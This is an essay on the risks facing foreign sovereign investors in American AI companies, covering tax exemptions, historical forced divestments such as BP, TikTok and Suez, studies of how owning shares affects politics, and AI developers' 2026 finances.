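A government can impose a dividend tax on foreign shareholders alone. The United States normally takes 30 percent of dividends paid to foreign shareholders, but treaties reduce the rate for many countries. Japan's treaty, for example, lowers it to 10 percent for most companies and to 5 percent for those with at least a tenth of the votes in the company paying the dividend.

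Singapore, Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no such general tax treaty with the United States. Their governments rely on Section 892 of the US tax code, which exempts a foreign government's income from American stocks and bonds. The exemption does not cover income from commercial activities, or from a government-controlled company that engages in them. A 1 percent stake in a developer falls far short of control, so GIC should qualify for the exemption.

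MGX is less certain to qualify for the exemption. An investment company can use it only if a single foreign state owns the whole company and no private person shares in its earnings. G42, one of MGX's founders, has private shareholders, and MGX has raised money from outside investors. A state fund such as Mubadala might still claim the exemption for its own share if it invested through a partnership.

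For now the exemption is worth little on AI shares. Anthropic plans no dividends, as Mowshowitz notes, and the United States does not usually tax foreigners' gains from selling listed stock. The exemption would become much more valuable if AI companies began paying large dividends. On $200 billion of annual dividends, a 1 percent holder would get $2 billion with the exemption and $1.4 billion without it. A company could reduce the tax on holders who lost the exemption by buying back shares instead, since the tax code generally treats a buyback as a sale.

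Congress came close to removing the exemption for some governments in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill whose Section 899 would have raised taxes on investors from countries with taxes the bill classed as unfair to American companies, and ended the exemption for those countries' governments. The rate would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, to as much as 50 percent on dividends. Japan and South Korea had adopted one of the listed taxes, a part of the global minimum tax on large companies. Singapore and the Gulf states had not, so the measure would probably have affected American allies in Asia more than the Gulf funds.

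Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Congress to drop Section 899 in June, after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the minimum tax. Congress did so before the budget became law in July. The United States had used the measure's threat to foreign investors' money as a bargaining tool.

A later Congress could revive the tax on foreign holders' dividends. Those holders could not expect compensation for an ordinary tax increase, and American shareholders would have little reason to object, because their own dividends would be unaffected. A fund could avoid the tax by selling its listed shares to an American, but would then give up its claim on later AI profits.

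## What happened when states acted against foreign owners of strategic companies

In 1988 Britain made Kuwait, a friendly state, give up more than half of its shares in British Petroleum (BP), Britain's largest company. This is the closest precedent for a government acting against a sovereign wealth fund's stake in an AI developer. In five other cases, states treated foreign owners more harshly, though most of the owners still got some money. The amount depended less on their shares than on what else they or their governments could withhold.

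| Case | Foreign holding | What the owners got | Their main leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and BP, 1988 | Kuwait, 21.6% | About £1.95 billion, within months | London's reputation with foreign investors |
| United States and TikTok, 2024–26 | ByteDance, all of the US business | A low price, plus continuing fees | An algorithm that China could refuse to export |
| Netherlands and Nexperia, since 2025 | Wingtech, 100% | Nothing so far | A factory in China |
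| Egypt and the Suez Canal, 1956 | British government, 44%; private owners, mostly French | £E28.3 million by 1964, plus the company's foreign assets | Egyptian money frozen abroad |
| United States and General Aniline, 1942 | A Swiss company, about 89% | Roughly $122 million, after 23 years | A lawsuit that held up the sale |
| Russia and Western owners, since 2022 | Often 100% | From nothing to a fraction of the value | Brands, gas purchases and frozen Russian reserves |

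### Kuwait's shares in BP

In October 1987 the British government put its last 31.5 percent of BP up for sale just as stock markets crashed. Few investors wanted the shares, but the Kuwait Investment Office, which invested for Kuwait's government from London, kept buying until it owned 21.6 percent of BP. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *British Tell Kuwait to Cut BP Stake* thought Kuwait had effectively bailed Britain out. A minister denied this in Parliament, calling the purchase "entirely a commercial decision" (Hansard's *BP Kuwaiti Shareholding* (1988)).

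The Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a British regulator, accepted that for the time being Kuwait wanted only to protect its investment, but it expected any government to follow its national interest eventually. Kuwait belonged to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and the commission thought Kuwait's interests would diverge from Britain's as oil outside OPEC ran out. According to the fair trading director's advice, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor's Papers on Oil Policy Including the Privatisation of British Petroleum (BP)* (1988), the commission feared that Kuwait might get a director onto BP's board, interfere when the company raised capital, or cause it to explore less for new oil.

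Kuwait offered to use no more than 14.9 percent of the votes. The commission rejected this kind of voting limit because it would leave BP's board uncertain, and recommended a maximum stake of 9.9 percent, just below the level at which a shareholder could call a company meeting. After this decision, investors can't assume that limiting their votes will reassure a government. SoftBank's 13 percent stake in OpenAI would exceed the limit recommended for BP, while MGX's and GIC's stakes in Anthropic are far below it.

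Analysts expected Kuwait to lose about $593 million in a forced sale of its BP shares. The British government gave it three years to sell, after the commission had suggested one year and Kuwait had asked for five (Los Angeles Times, 1988). BP then bought 790 million of the shares for about £1.95 billion, or 247 pence each, and cancelled them. Kuwait first had to pay the £830 million it still owed on the shares, which the government had sold in instalments. BP said Kuwait was also entitled to a tax credit on the sale (Hansard, 1989), so it may have lost less than analysts expected.

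Kuwait's good relations with Britain did not stop Britain from ordering it to sell BP shares. The governor of the Emirati central bank said the order showed how vulnerable Arab investments were, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Gulf favoured to buy B.P*. But British officials had a reason to let Kuwait sell in an orderly way, because the fair trading director warned that needlessly harsh treatment could damage London's reputation as an international capital market.

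### TikTok's American business

In April 2024, the United States passed a law to make ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, give up control of the app. Congress feared that China could make ByteDance hand over data on 170 million American users or change what they saw. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance gave up control. Under the law, a stake of 20 percent or more held by owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea is enough to count as foreign control. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, but President Trump postponed enforcement for a year while he negotiated a sale.

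In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American app into a joint venture and kept 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX took 15 percent each. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors got 30.1 percent, and other new investors got the remaining 5 percent.

Vice President JD Vance had valued TikTok's American business at about $14 billion, which would make MGX's stake worth $2.1 billion. Many outside estimates were at least twice as high. But ByteDance lost less than the price suggests, because it kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping operations and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture. Bloomberg News reported before the deal closed that licence fees and its remaining shares could give ByteDance about half of the venture's profits.

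TikTok's algorithm was ByteDance's main leverage. China had restricted exports of such technology since 2020, so a buyer needed Beijing's approval to get it. Trump discussed the sale in trade talks with China. ByteDance also had large American investors, who would have lost money if the app had closed.

The UAE was not on the law's list of adversaries, so MGX could buy part of the business that a Chinese company had to sell. Friendly relations between governments mattered more here than in the BP case, although Congress could later add a country to the list.

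### Wingtech's loss of control at Nexperia

In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, had bought Nexperia in a deal worth about $3.6 billion and owned all of it. The government did not make Wingtech sell any of its stake. The minister feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. American officials had also told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape US export restrictions.

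A week later an Amsterdam court placed all but one of Wingtech's shares under a custodian, who votes them. The court had already suspended Zhang. Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer run the company.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The plant had supplied about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. In November 2025, after China relaxed the ban, the minister suspended the emergency order. The Dongguan plant gave China leverage over the Dutch government but not over the court, whose measures stayed in force.

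Courts in China and the Netherlands have since issued competing orders in the dispute. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and others, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese operations for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

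The court-appointed officials are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech has received no compensation, and by mid-November 2026 its share price had fallen by more than 70 percent for the year (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). Wingtech's leverage may also be shrinking. The Dongguan plant has resumed work after looking for other suppliers of the silicon wafers that Nexperia used to send from Europe. That helps the Chinese business survive but also makes it easier for the company's two halves to separate permanently.

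### Britain and the Suez Canal Company

Egypt nationalized the entire Suez Canal Company in July 1956. The company had its headquarters in Paris and many French shareholders, and the British government owned 44 percent of the shares. President Gamal Abdel Nasser acted a few days after the United States and then Britain withdrew offers to help finance Egypt's Aswan Dam, and he said canal revenue would pay for the dam. He promised shareholders the closing stock market price, according to a contemporary news report reprinted by the Khaleej Times.

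Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel that autumn but withdrew under American pressure. Britain had been the company's largest shareholder, but it had less power inside the company than its stake implied because votes were not proportional to shares.

Representatives of the Suez Canal Company's shareholders settled with Egypt in April 1958. Egypt would pay the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, worth about £29 million, and they would keep the company's assets outside Egypt. On the day before the nationalization, the British government's 44 percent stake alone had been worth about £29 million, according to Hansard (1957).

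The payments were also slow. The owners kept £E5.3 million in canal tolls that they had collected since the nationalization, and Egypt was to pay the other £E23 million in interest-free yearly instalments from 1959 to 1964. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the whole sum was worth about £E25 million when the parties signed. The owners also lost the right to run the canal for the rest of their concession, which would have expired in 1968. But Britain considered these terms better than Nasser's original offer, partly because the owners kept profitable assets abroad (Hansard 1958). The company used those assets to start again as an investment firm.

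The owners' leverage was Egyptian money frozen abroad, which Egypt could recover by paying compensation. Time reported that the United States and Britain had frozen $280 million of Egyptian assets. Britain's foreign secretary called the accounts Britain had blocked "our security for the claims of British subjects", according to Hansard's *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement*. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* records that American officials had agreed to release Egypt's money once there was a deal or substantial progress towards one. The Treasury lifted its controls the day after the two sides signed.

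### General Aniline and the German companies

The United States treated German property less generously after the Second World War than after the First. The Senate Finance Committee argued in *Settlement of War Claims Bill of 1928* (1928) that the country owed German owners for the ships and patents it had taken. Congress agreed that year to return 80 percent of the seized German property the government still held, and kept the rest as security for American claims against Germany.

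After 1945, Congress used seized German assets to pay American war claims. Ludwig's *Confiscation is always a dirty business* finds that the US government issued most of its seizure orders after Germany's defeat and continued until 1953. A campaign to return the property failed, even though West Germany was becoming an ally by then.

The largest company the government seized was General Aniline and Film, which made dyes and cameras. On paper, its main owner was Interhandel, a Swiss company. American officials believed Interhandel was a front for the German chemical company IG Farben, and Interhandel could recover the shares only by proving that it wasn't.

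Interhandel sued in 1948, and the case was still unresolved sixteen years later. Switzerland also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which in 1959 declined to decide the dispute. The two sides agreed to split the proceeds from the contested 89 percent of the seized shares equally, with Interhandel paying $23.9 million for taxes and expenses, according to *Settlement of Interhandel Case* (1964).

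The government sold the company's stock in 1965 for just over $329 million. Interhandel's half of the contested part came to about $146 million, or $122 million after the $23.9 million payment. The $122 million was 42 percent of the value of the shares Interhandel had claimed, and it was paid 23 years after the seizure. The lawsuit gave Interhandel leverage because the government could not sell the stock until Congress passed a special act in 1962.

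Even American owners had trouble getting their money. The government had also seized General Dyestuff, a related dye company whose shareholders included American employees. The employees won their case in 1971, when a court found that they were not holding the shares for IG Farben at the time of the seizure, although Farben could have taken control of the company as late as 1938 (Durfee (1971), in *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States*).

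### Western owners in Russia

Russia punished many foreign owners without formally taking their shares. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Europe and their allies froze about $300 billion of its reserves. Russia then required owners from "unfriendly" countries to get official permission before selling their businesses. At first they had to sell for at least 50 percent below market value. Since October 2024 the minimum discount has been 60 percent, and the state also requires a payment of 35 percent of the market value. The seller of a business worth $100 million can therefore receive at most $40 million, or $5 million if it also has to make the payment.

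In April 2023 Russia took control of power plants belonging to Fortum, a company mostly owned by the Finnish state, by putting them under "temporary management". Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion and began arbitration the following year. Russia did the same to the Danish brewer Carlsberg's Russian business in July 2023. Unlike Fortum, Carlsberg had brands to bargain with, and in December 2024 it sold the business for about $320 million in a deal that also settled disputes over those brands.

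Foreign owners could keep their stakes in Russia's Sakhalin energy projects even if Russia considered their countries unfriendly. When Russia transferred the Sakhalin-1 oil project to a new operator in 2022, ExxonMobil lost its 30 percent, but India's state oil company and a Japanese consortium kept their stakes. India had stayed on good terms with Russia, while Japan was on Russia's list of unfriendly countries. Two Japanese trading houses also kept their shares in the neighbouring Sakhalin-2 gas project, which supplies Japan. ExxonMobil had announced that it was leaving, whereas the Japanese owners wanted to stay, and Russia had a reason to keep Japan as a large customer.

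Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a better comparison for GIC or MGX. At the end of 2021 it owned small stakes in about 50 Russian companies, together worth around $3 billion. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian stock market closed to foreigners and sanctions further restricted trading. The fund wrote off most of the value but still owned the shares. Russia has allowed companies to pay dividends to such investors only into restricted accounts.

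Russia's frozen reserves did not protect Western owners the way Egypt's frozen money had after Suez. Western governments had frozen the reserves because of the war and would not have released them just because Russia treated Carlsberg well. Russia presented its own seizures as retaliation.

### How often governments take foreign companies

These six cases are well known because they were unusual, so they are poor evidence of how likely a seizure is. In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), one of the first large counts of forced divestments, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin found 511 acts against 1,535 foreign-owned companies in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, or about 30 acts a year. He estimated that these governments took fewer than 5 percent of the foreign companies operating in their countries.

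Kobrin counted forced sales and some renegotiated contracts as well as formal expropriations, as long as ownership changed hands. The BP and TikTok cases would qualify if he had not limited his count to developing countries. The Nexperia case might not qualify even then, because Wingtech still owns Nexperia's shares.

The number of takings rose and then fell sharply. In a 1984 update, Kobrin counted 83 acts of expropriation in 1975 but 17 in 1979. Many newly independent countries had already taken the foreign companies they most wanted. Officials had also become better at collecting money through taxes and regulation while leaving foreigners as owners on paper.

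*Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* (Christopher Hajzler, 2012) extended the record to 2006 and found a modest revival in expropriations after the early 1990s. Governments took oil and mining companies far more often than those industries' share of foreign investment would suggest, especially when mineral prices were high. AI developers could be similarly tempting if they earned very large profits, although their engineers, unlike an oil field, could leave after a seizure.

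*Sovereign Theft* (Michael Tomz and Mark Wright, 2010) found that government defaults were common in the 1930s and 1980s, while expropriations peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, when banks were lending heavily to developing countries. This weakens the argument that the United States would leave foreign shares alone to protect its credit. Lenders have often kept lending to governments that seized companies, perhaps because they saw the risks of expropriation and default as separate.

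None of these studies gives a reliable probability for the United States. Most of the countries they cover had small capital markets and far less to lose from frightening foreign investors. The targets were usually foreign-controlled companies, many dating from colonial times, rather than 1 percent stakes in a company with American founders. The datasets also count a small factory and a national oil company as one firm each, so they are a poor measure of how much value governments took.

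### Why some owners got better terms

Owners got their money fastest when they could sell to a willing buyer. BP wanted to buy Kuwait's shares to end the uncertainty over them, and TikTok's buyers needed ByteDance's algorithm. Interhandel had to wait for a settlement because the United States already held its shares. A fund with listed Anthropic shares would be in Kuwait's position if the government ordered it to sell, but closer to Norway's position in Russia if the government froze the shares.

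Friendly relations between governments helped foreign owners most by improving the terms they got. Kuwait still could not keep its stake, and German companies did not get their property back after West Germany became a US ally. No friendly sovereign fund in these cases lost a small, passive stake, which is reassuring for GIC. It is less reassuring for the Gulf funds, because a small stake protected Norway's fund only until Norway and Russia fell out.

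Foreign owners' bargaining power nearly always came from something other than their shares, which favours the Asian chipmakers over the funds. Abu Dhabi could use the American-owned data centres on its territory as leverage, but doing so could end its access to new chips. GIC has no comparable asset. Apart from Singapore's trade agreement, it would have to rely on American officials' wish to keep foreign investors' trust, much as Kuwait relied on the same wish in Britain.

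## Whether owning part of another country's gains changes how states and voters behave

Bostrom expects a government or an elite that owns part of another country's success to become less willing to harm that country, in addition to gaining something to bargain with. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on Israeli voters, English members of Parliament and pairs of states. In some of these studies ownership did change politics, but mainly that of the owners. Foreign holders of AI shares need restraint from the United States, which is not the owner in this case.

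### Israeli voters with Palestinian shares

Israel's left and right disagree mainly about whether to make concessions for peace with the Palestinians. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave financial assets to randomly chosen voters before the March 2015 election to see whether this would affect their views.

The 1,345 participants were Jewish Israelis from an online survey panel. Of these, 414 got Israeli assets, 416 got Palestinian assets such as shares in the Bank of Palestine, and 206 got money to invest, nearly all of them in a Tel Aviv stock index. The other 309, the control group, got nothing. Each portfolio was initially worth $50 or $100. For up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings each week, and anyone who made no decision lost that tenth. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys. When they later asked participants what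 the investment study could teach researchers, only eight mentioned politics.

In the control group, 24.8 percent voted for left-wing parties and 35.8 percent for right-wing ones. Among people offered assets, 30.9 percent voted for the left and 31.2 percent for the right. After adjusting for earlier votes and personal characteristics, Jha and Shayo estimate that the offer raised the left's vote share by 5.9 percentage points and lowered the right's by 4.4 points, though the second estimate is less certain. The sample included extra centrist voters, who change parties more easily. Reweighting it to match the electorate reduced the effect on the left's share to 4.3 points.

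Participants also became more willing to accept specific concessions, including dividing Jerusalem. But they moved towards the view that poor people should take care of themselves, so they did not become more generous in general.

Jha and Shayo think that votes shifted because following the market made people more aware of what conflict costs the national economy. Personal financial gain was probably not the reason. Jha and Shayo cashed out about a third of the portfolios just before the election, so those participants no longer had shares that a peace process might make more valuable, but their votes shifted at least as much as the others'. A $50 portfolio also shifted votes almost as much as a $100 one.

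The effect on party preference persisted after participants no longer held the assets. In April 2016, Jha and Shayo reached 943 of the participants again, and those in the asset group were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to favour a left-wing party. By then, the difference in support for peace concessions was no longer statistically significant.

Palestinian assets are a better comparison for foreign AI shares than Israeli assets. Their estimated effect on votes was about half as large, although the difference could be due to chance. People who received them were less likely to take part and more likely to sell than those who received Israeli assets. Israeli shares also performed better during the experiment, which makes the two effects hard to compare.

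The experiment is good evidence that small holdings can change voters' minds. It does not test Bostrom's argument about incentives, because the effect did not depend on having money at stake, though Jha and Shayo do not rule out that larger stakes would add such an incentive. A sovereign fund's managers would also learn little from a few weeks of trading, and the effects tended to be larger among people who had not recently traded shares.

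Voters also affect policy only indirectly. If one Israeli voter in ten had received assets and the left had gained 4.3 points among those voters, it would have gained 0.43 points nationally, or about half a seat in the 120-seat parliament.

### English members of Parliament with overseas shares

Jha's historical study bears more directly on government because it measures the behaviour of legislators. In the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, English landowners could for the first time buy shares in overseas trading ventures. In an interview, Kinni's *Saumitra Jha* (2015), Jha says that about 23 percent of the members of Parliament (MPs) who served between 1575 and 1630 did so. The king had wide powers over foreign trade and taxed it heavily. Overseas customs grew from 5.2 percent of royal revenue in 1552 to 52.5 percent in 1642, and what the king took reduced investors' earnings.

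In *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes*, Jha (2015) found that owning overseas shares made moderate MPs with no background in trade around 20 percentage points more likely to support Parliament against the king. The study drew on 1,842 biographies. Because MPs who bought shares may already have disliked the king, Jha used the fact that only some MPs were legally able to sign share contracts when companies offered new shares.

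Jha found that among 528 members of the Parliament that fought the king, those who had invested overseas were 16 to 23 percentage points more likely to rebel, depending on the statistical model. Investors in domestic companies were no more likely to rebel than anyone else, which makes it less likely that shareholders rebelled simply because they were willing to take risks.

These results support Bostrom's claim that influential shareholders will defend their property against their own government. They are less encouraging about peace, because the dispute led to a civil war that killed around 200,000 people. England also went to war with the Dutch over trade in 1652, three years after Parliament's side executed the king. The Dutch had been attacking English trading companies for decades, so English shareholders had little reason to want good relations with them.

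English investors also sat in the legislature of the state they wanted to restrain, which gave them a power that GIC and MGX lack. The closest American equivalent is a member of Congress who owns Anthropic shares. Such a member has a reason to oppose nationalization, but could gain if the government cancelled only foreigners' shares.

### Direct investment and armed conflict

Country-level studies measure how governments actually behave, but researchers cannot assign investments at random. Most of these studies cover foreign direct investment, which usually means owning at least 10 percent of a business abroad. SoftBank's 13 percent of OpenAI would qualify. MGX's and GIC's stakes in Anthropic would count as portfolio investment, which these studies leave out.

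In *Globalization and International Conflict*, Polachek, Seiglie and Xiang studied investment among 53 countries in the 1990s. They measured relations using about 450,000 events from news reports, scored on a scale from military attacks to close cooperation. When investment between two countries was 10 percent higher, the margin by which cooperation exceeded conflict was 3.3 percent larger.

In their model, this happens because the investing country fears confiscation, much as in the hostage argument. The more American shares the UAE owns, the more it could lose by a hostile act. The United States would be restrained in the same way only if Americans owned property in the UAE. Polachek and colleagues add that the host country may also behave well to attract more investment, but that incentive depends on money that investors have not yet committed.

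Other studies link direct investment to less violence. *Foreign direct investment and militarized international conflict* (Bussmann 2010) found that countries with more incoming investment between 1980 and 2000 had a lower risk of deadly disputes. *Foreign Direct Investment and Territorial Disputes* (Lee and Mitchell) found that investment between two countries made serious violence over territorial claims less likely, but did not stop them from making new claims on each other's territory.

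The main difficulty is that companies prefer to invest where they expect peace. Grover and Vézina, in *The Impact of Conflict on Foreign Investments*, found that armed conflict was associated with 16.5 percent fewer new foreign projects between 2010 and 2023. Showing that the investment came first does not solve the problem, because investors anticipate peace. Carter, Wellhausen and Huth (2019), in *International Law, Territorial Disputes, and Foreign Direct Investment*, argue that companies invest more even before a territorial dispute is settled if the dispute's characteristics point towards peace.

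Polachek and colleagues tried to separate the effect of investment on relations between countries from the effect of relations on investment by estimating both together. They found that 10 percent better relations went with 9.8 percent more investment, an effect about three times as strong as that of investment on relations. Their method assumes that school enrolment and the number of telephone lines, among other factors, affect investment without directly affecting how countries get along. That is debatable, since richer and better-educated countries may cooperate more for reasons other than investment. They also did not control for lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as a long alliance.

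Bussmann still found that direct investment reduced conflict after allowing for conflict's effect on investment, so direct investment probably helps a little. That conclusion is harder to extend to small stakes in listed companies. Polachek and colleagues expect direct investment to discourage conflict partly because investors cannot easily withdraw it, whereas GIC could sell its Anthropic shares within weeks if relations worsened.

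### The UAE's turn away from Chinese technology

The UAE is the closest current example of a foreign holder changing its behaviour. It has bought shares in American AI companies and loosened its technological ties with China, although its American critics doubt that the break is complete. But the order of events suggests that it loosened those ties more to get chips than to protect its shares.

| Date | Event |
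|---|---|
| August 2023 | The United States begins requiring licences to export Nvidia's best AI chips to some Middle Eastern countries |
| December 2023 | G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, says the company is phasing out Chinese hardware |
| February 2024 | G42 says it has sold its investments in China |
| March 2024 | Abu Dhabi launches MGX, and an Emirati firm agrees to buy Anthropic shares from FTX |
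| April 2024 | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42, which gives security assurances to the American and Emirati governments |
| October 2024 | MGX buys shares in OpenAI |

G42 started cutting its Chinese ties before MGX existed and before any Emirati investor is known to have owned part of Anthropic or OpenAI. Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 had to choose between American and Chinese partners and wanted to keep its access to American chips.

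For decades, Abu Dhabi's funds had also owned American shares worth many billions of dollars. G42 had invested in Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, in 2021. These holdings had not stopped G42 from working with Huawei. The new factor in 2023 was that Washington could refuse to license the chips G42 needed.

The UAE's change was also narrow. Its main telephone companies kept Huawei equipment in their networks, and its air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in August 2023 and again in July 2024. A government worried mainly about the value of its American shares would have had reason to avoid anything that might anger Washington. The UAE acted more like a government that wanted chips, which could concentrate its changes on the company that would receive them.

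The prospect of owning shares may still have influenced the UAE's decision to break with China, even before it owned any. Emirati officials might have expected the break to let them invest in American AI as well as buy chips. MGX's gains since then also give Abu Dhabi more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. If Chinese chips became good enough to replace American ones and the UAE still avoided Chinese suppliers, its shares would be a more plausible reason.

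### Whose behaviour would have to change

Even if owning shares did keep the UAE close to the United States, the shares would restrain the UAE, not the United States. Washington might welcome this because it could threaten the shares to influence the UAE, but that does not protect MGX from Washington.

The Israeli experiment has the same limitation. Jha and Shayo gave assets to Israelis and measured how Israelis voted. They did not test whether Israelis became more conciliatory when Palestinians owned Israeli shares, which would be the equivalent of foreigners owning shares in Anthropic. Researchers could test this by telling American voters how much of an AI company foreigners own, then asking whether they would support seizing the shares. Some voters might feel that a friendly country deserved its share, while others might be angry that foreigners owned any of the company.

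In two of Jha's other historical examples, people who might have caused trouble also became owners. In his interview with Kinni, he describes how Japan's government gave the samurai bonds in return for their feudal rights in the nineteenth century. The samurai most likely to resist modernisation became bankers and invested in local merchants. In the early United States, wealthy and ordinary people both bought into institutions such as the country's first national bank, which gave them a shared interest in peace between the states.

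Foreign ownership of American AI companies may therefore help with one of Bostrom's two aims by making other countries less inclined to sabotage the leading developer, provided they own enough to care. It does much less for the other aim, which is to give the United States a reason to keep sharing the profits.

### Cross-holdings

Cross-holdings, in which each side owns part of the other's companies, could partly solve this problem. If the United States seized MGX's shares, the UAE could seize American property in return, so both governments would have something to lose.

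Microsoft already has property in the UAE that could be seized in retaliation. It holds shares in G42 and has data centres in the country, where it plans to have invested a total of $15.2 billion by the end of 2029. MGX's stake in Anthropic, if it is 1.5 percent, was worth $22.5 billion at the offer price. These amounts are similar enough for retaliation to matter, and Microsoft would have a strong reason to lobby against a seizure of MGX's stake.

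A large jump in AI profits would upset the balance. If Anthropic became worth $20 trillion, the same 1.5 percent would be worth $300 billion, while data centres in the desert would probably gain much less. A better cross-holding would be in companies whose value rises with the developer's. Foreign investors, many of them American, own about 70 percent of TSMC and about half of Samsung Electronics, and both companies should do well if AI does.

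A threat to retaliate also has to be believable. American companies have more than $300 billion of direct investment in Singapore, about twenty times the value of GIC's Anthropic stake at the offer price. Singapore could in theory seize some of it, but that would badly damage its own economy, which depends on foreign companies trusting it. Taiwan and South Korea would hesitate because they rely on American military support.

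Cross-holdings also do not reliably prevent serious conflict. Russia invaded Ukraine despite the Western businesses on its territory and its own reserves in the West. Cross-holdings seem better at discouraging a government from seizing a foreign fund's shares for profit when it has no larger quarrel with the fund's country.

The effect would also depend on which Americans owned the foreign shares. A company like Microsoft can lobby, but Jha and Shayo's results suggest that small holdings might influence voters too. They propose that donors give people in conflict zones money to invest in their own national or regional stock markets. Giving $50 of foreign shares to each of about 265 million American adults would cost roughly $13 billion, less than MGX's estimated gain on Anthropic. A Gulf government could afford this, but handing out shares to American voters would look like the foreign influence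 its critics already fear.

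## Whether AI profits would reach shareholders, and which countries would be left out

Even if no government interferes with a stake, it is worth only what the company eventually earns for its owners. So far, frontier developers have spent about as much as they have taken in, or far more. Much of AI's value goes to customers, suppliers and employees before shareholders get anything, and most countries own few shares.

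### Who gets paid before shareholders

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, identifies two large costs in the company's filing, $5.0 billion for computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion to match employees' charitable donations. Anthropic spent $103 for every $100 of revenue, including $29 on short-term computing and $12 on donation matching.

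Computing rented at short notice costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead. If Anthropic had paid a fifth less for this computing, it would have made a profit of more than $400 million. Suppliers can charge these prices while computing is scarce. This helps Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies make much of the world's advanced chips and memory. For example, TSMC and SK hynix can profit from AI in a year when Anthropic's shareholders get nothing.

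Customers gain when developers compete on price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, slightly more than its operating loss. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. If AI follows that pattern, people in countries without shares could still gain a great deal as users. But they would need access to the models, which the United States can restrict through export controls.

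OpenAI is much further from a profit. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, partly because of price cuts, but that its losses also rose.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
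| Long-term computing bill | About $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing | $856 billion planned as of July |

Anthropic's adjusted margin is positive because it leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charge. OpenAI also counts revenue differently from Anthropic, including only its own share of some sales made through partners.

OpenAI had $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter and spent $3.5 billion running its models for customers, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That left $2.2 billion, far less than the $8.6 billion it spent on research and development to build its next models. Employees also received over $2.3 billion in stock, equal to 40 percent of revenue, which dilutes the stakes held by SoftBank and MGX.

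Most of any future profit could go into more computing. Anthropic's computing commitments extend over about two decades and equal thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI gave investors a computing target of $600 billion in February and raised it to $856 billion by July (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and $40 billion next year (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

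Shareholders can do well even when a company spends heavily. Amazon went decades without paying a dividend, and its early investors still got rich by selling shares. Anthropic has no plans to pay dividends soon either, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026), but GIC can sell its shares whenever it likes.

A share keeps its price, though, only while buyers believe the company will eventually pay its owners. If every developer has to spend its profits on the next model to keep its customers, shareholders may never be paid. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. If so, it is unlikely to cut its research spending soon.

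### What a public benefit corporation may put ahead of profit

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so each company's directors must weigh profit against the interests of people the business affects and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's original purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026).

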